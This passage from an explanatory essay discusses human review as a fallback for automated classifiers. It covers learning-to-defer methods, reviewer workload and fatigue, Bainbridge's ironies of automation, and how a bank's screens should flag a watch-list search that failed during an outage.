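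These results assume that the experts never make mistakes, and that the mix of questions and the experts' speed don't change over time. But the mix does change in an outage, when the share of uncertain cases jumps.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social networks and allows both the number of incoming posts and reviewer capacity to vary. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Platforms typically send a post to a reviewer if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. When many borderline posts arrive together, the queue overflows, and when few arrive, reviewers have time for posts that the thresholds exclude.

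Their method estimates the harm that a wrong automatic decision would do while people can still see the post, and sends the post for review only if that expected harm is large enough compared with the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that if the longest time a post stays in view grows a hundredfold, the upper limit on their method's average excess loss grows tenfold. For a policy that uses only AI or only people, the excess loss can grow a hundredfold. The method also did better in their simulations than rules that ignore the queue.

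Reviewers differ, and they get tired. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) distributes fraud cases among several experts based on how many each can handle. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also considers each person's accumulated workload, so the system can adjust for changes in accuracy after many cases. It sets a minimum and a maximum share of cases for people, such as 55% and 65% when the model is meant to decide about 40%.

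*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns who is good at which task while keeping each person within a long-run limit. This limit may do little to protect reviewers during an outage, because a reviewer can be well below her monthly limit and still have far too many cases in one night.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Even with enough reviewers, the bank has to ask whether they can still do the job. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about factories and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the human operator's work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who then watches a machine all day and must take over when something unusual goes wrong. At that moment the operator needs to be more skilled than average, but has had less practice.

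Bainbridge observed that physical skills fade without use. Studies of plant operators showed that experienced operators move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while inexperienced ones overshoot back and forth. An experienced operator who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace it. She also worried that the first automated plants depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience.

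An operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge reports that some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in seconds must act on very little information. Experiments on vigilance had shown that people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens, so watching more closely isn't a solution. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the related point that an unskilled monitor wouldn't know what to look for.

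Her paper is an argument supported by other people's studies, and some of those studies found more mixed results than its title suggests. In one, a person controlling a single process did better by hand, but an autopilot improved the results in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather or similar conditions, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them time to think. Automation can help in a crisis if it keeps doing part of the work. This supports fallbacks such as the bank's second model, which leaves people fewer cases to decide.

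The San Francisco power cut is weak evidence for her argument about skill. Waymo's remote operators answer requests from cars every day, so they were hardly out of practice, and the company attributes the delays to the number of requests. The bank's reviewers fit her description better. The bank refers none of these payments when the list works, so a reviewer may first see a flagged payment without a watch-list result on the night of the outage. A border officer who usually relies on a passport reader may have the same difficulty with a printed page.

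Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so she argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her last irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

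A bank could have its 20 reviewers practise for 12 minutes a day by giving each of them two old flagged payments with the watch-list result removed. Over 60 working days they would review 2,400 payments, about 180 of them bad, and the bank could count how many of the bad ones they missed. If reviewers miss more than about 8%, blocking flagged payments is cheaper than referring them. With 180 bad payments, the measured miss rate would typically be within two percentage points of the true one, so the bank could tell whether its reviewers were missing far more than 8%. Repeating the exercise a year later would show whether their skills had faded.

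### What the reviewer can see

A reviewer may depend on the source that has failed. If the whole watch list is down, she can't search it by hand either, and must use the customer's history, a phone call or an old copy of the list. The example's assumption that reviewers are always right is therefore least plausible during such an outage, when the bank needs them.

A single failure can also cut off both the machine and the people who take over from it. CBS News reported that Waymo's cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed in the power cut. In its filing, Waymo doesn't mention this and attributes the delays to the volume of requests, though it says some of its facilities lost power. Whichever account is right, an operator should check that its reviewers don't need the same electricity, network or login system as the classifier they're replacing.

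The screen can mislead a reviewer even when she has other evidence. Suppose the program has recorded the timeout as "no hit", and a flagged payment reaches her for another reason, such as a customer's complaint. Her screen shows a risk of 3.1% and a watch-list search with no match, so she could reasonably release the payment. The records would then show that the program and a person agreed, but their agreement is worth little because both relied on a search that never finished.

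Correcting the score solves only part of this problem, because a risk of 7.5% can mean either that all the evidence has been checked and the case is slightly suspicious, or that the most important evidence is missing. In the second case, one search would settle most of the doubt by changing the risk to 96% with a hit or 3.1% without one. If the screen shows both figures beside the note that the list wasn't searched, the reviewer can see how much the missing result matters.

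The bank could also hide the score during the outage. Every flagged payment then has the same score, 7.5%, so it can't help a reviewer tell them apart. Hiding it loses almost nothing and prevents her from settling on a number before she has looked at the case, as the officers in Cluj settled on the wrong twin's record. On a normal day the score combines more evidence than she could weigh in six minutes, so hiding it would probably do more harm.

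Checking a computer's advice also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer too. She warns that a display that is ideal in normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones, and advises that operators shouldn't have to move between screens to make a single decision. So a note about the missing search should appear beside the score, not in a separate log.

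She also rejected graceful degradation as an aim for computers, because a system that gets worse gradually is harder to monitor, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Reliability engineers do want graceful degradation, but a classifier can partly satisfy both aims by working with its remaining inputs and displaying a prominent warning that one is missing.

The bank would have to measure whether reviewers act on such a warning. It could divide the 2,400 practice payments into three groups, showing the faulty 3.1% score in one, the corrected score with a warning in another, and no score in the third. Each group would contain about 60 bad payments. If reviewers missed around a fifth of them, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points between two groups' miss rates could easily be chance, so the bank would need more cases to detect a smaller effect.
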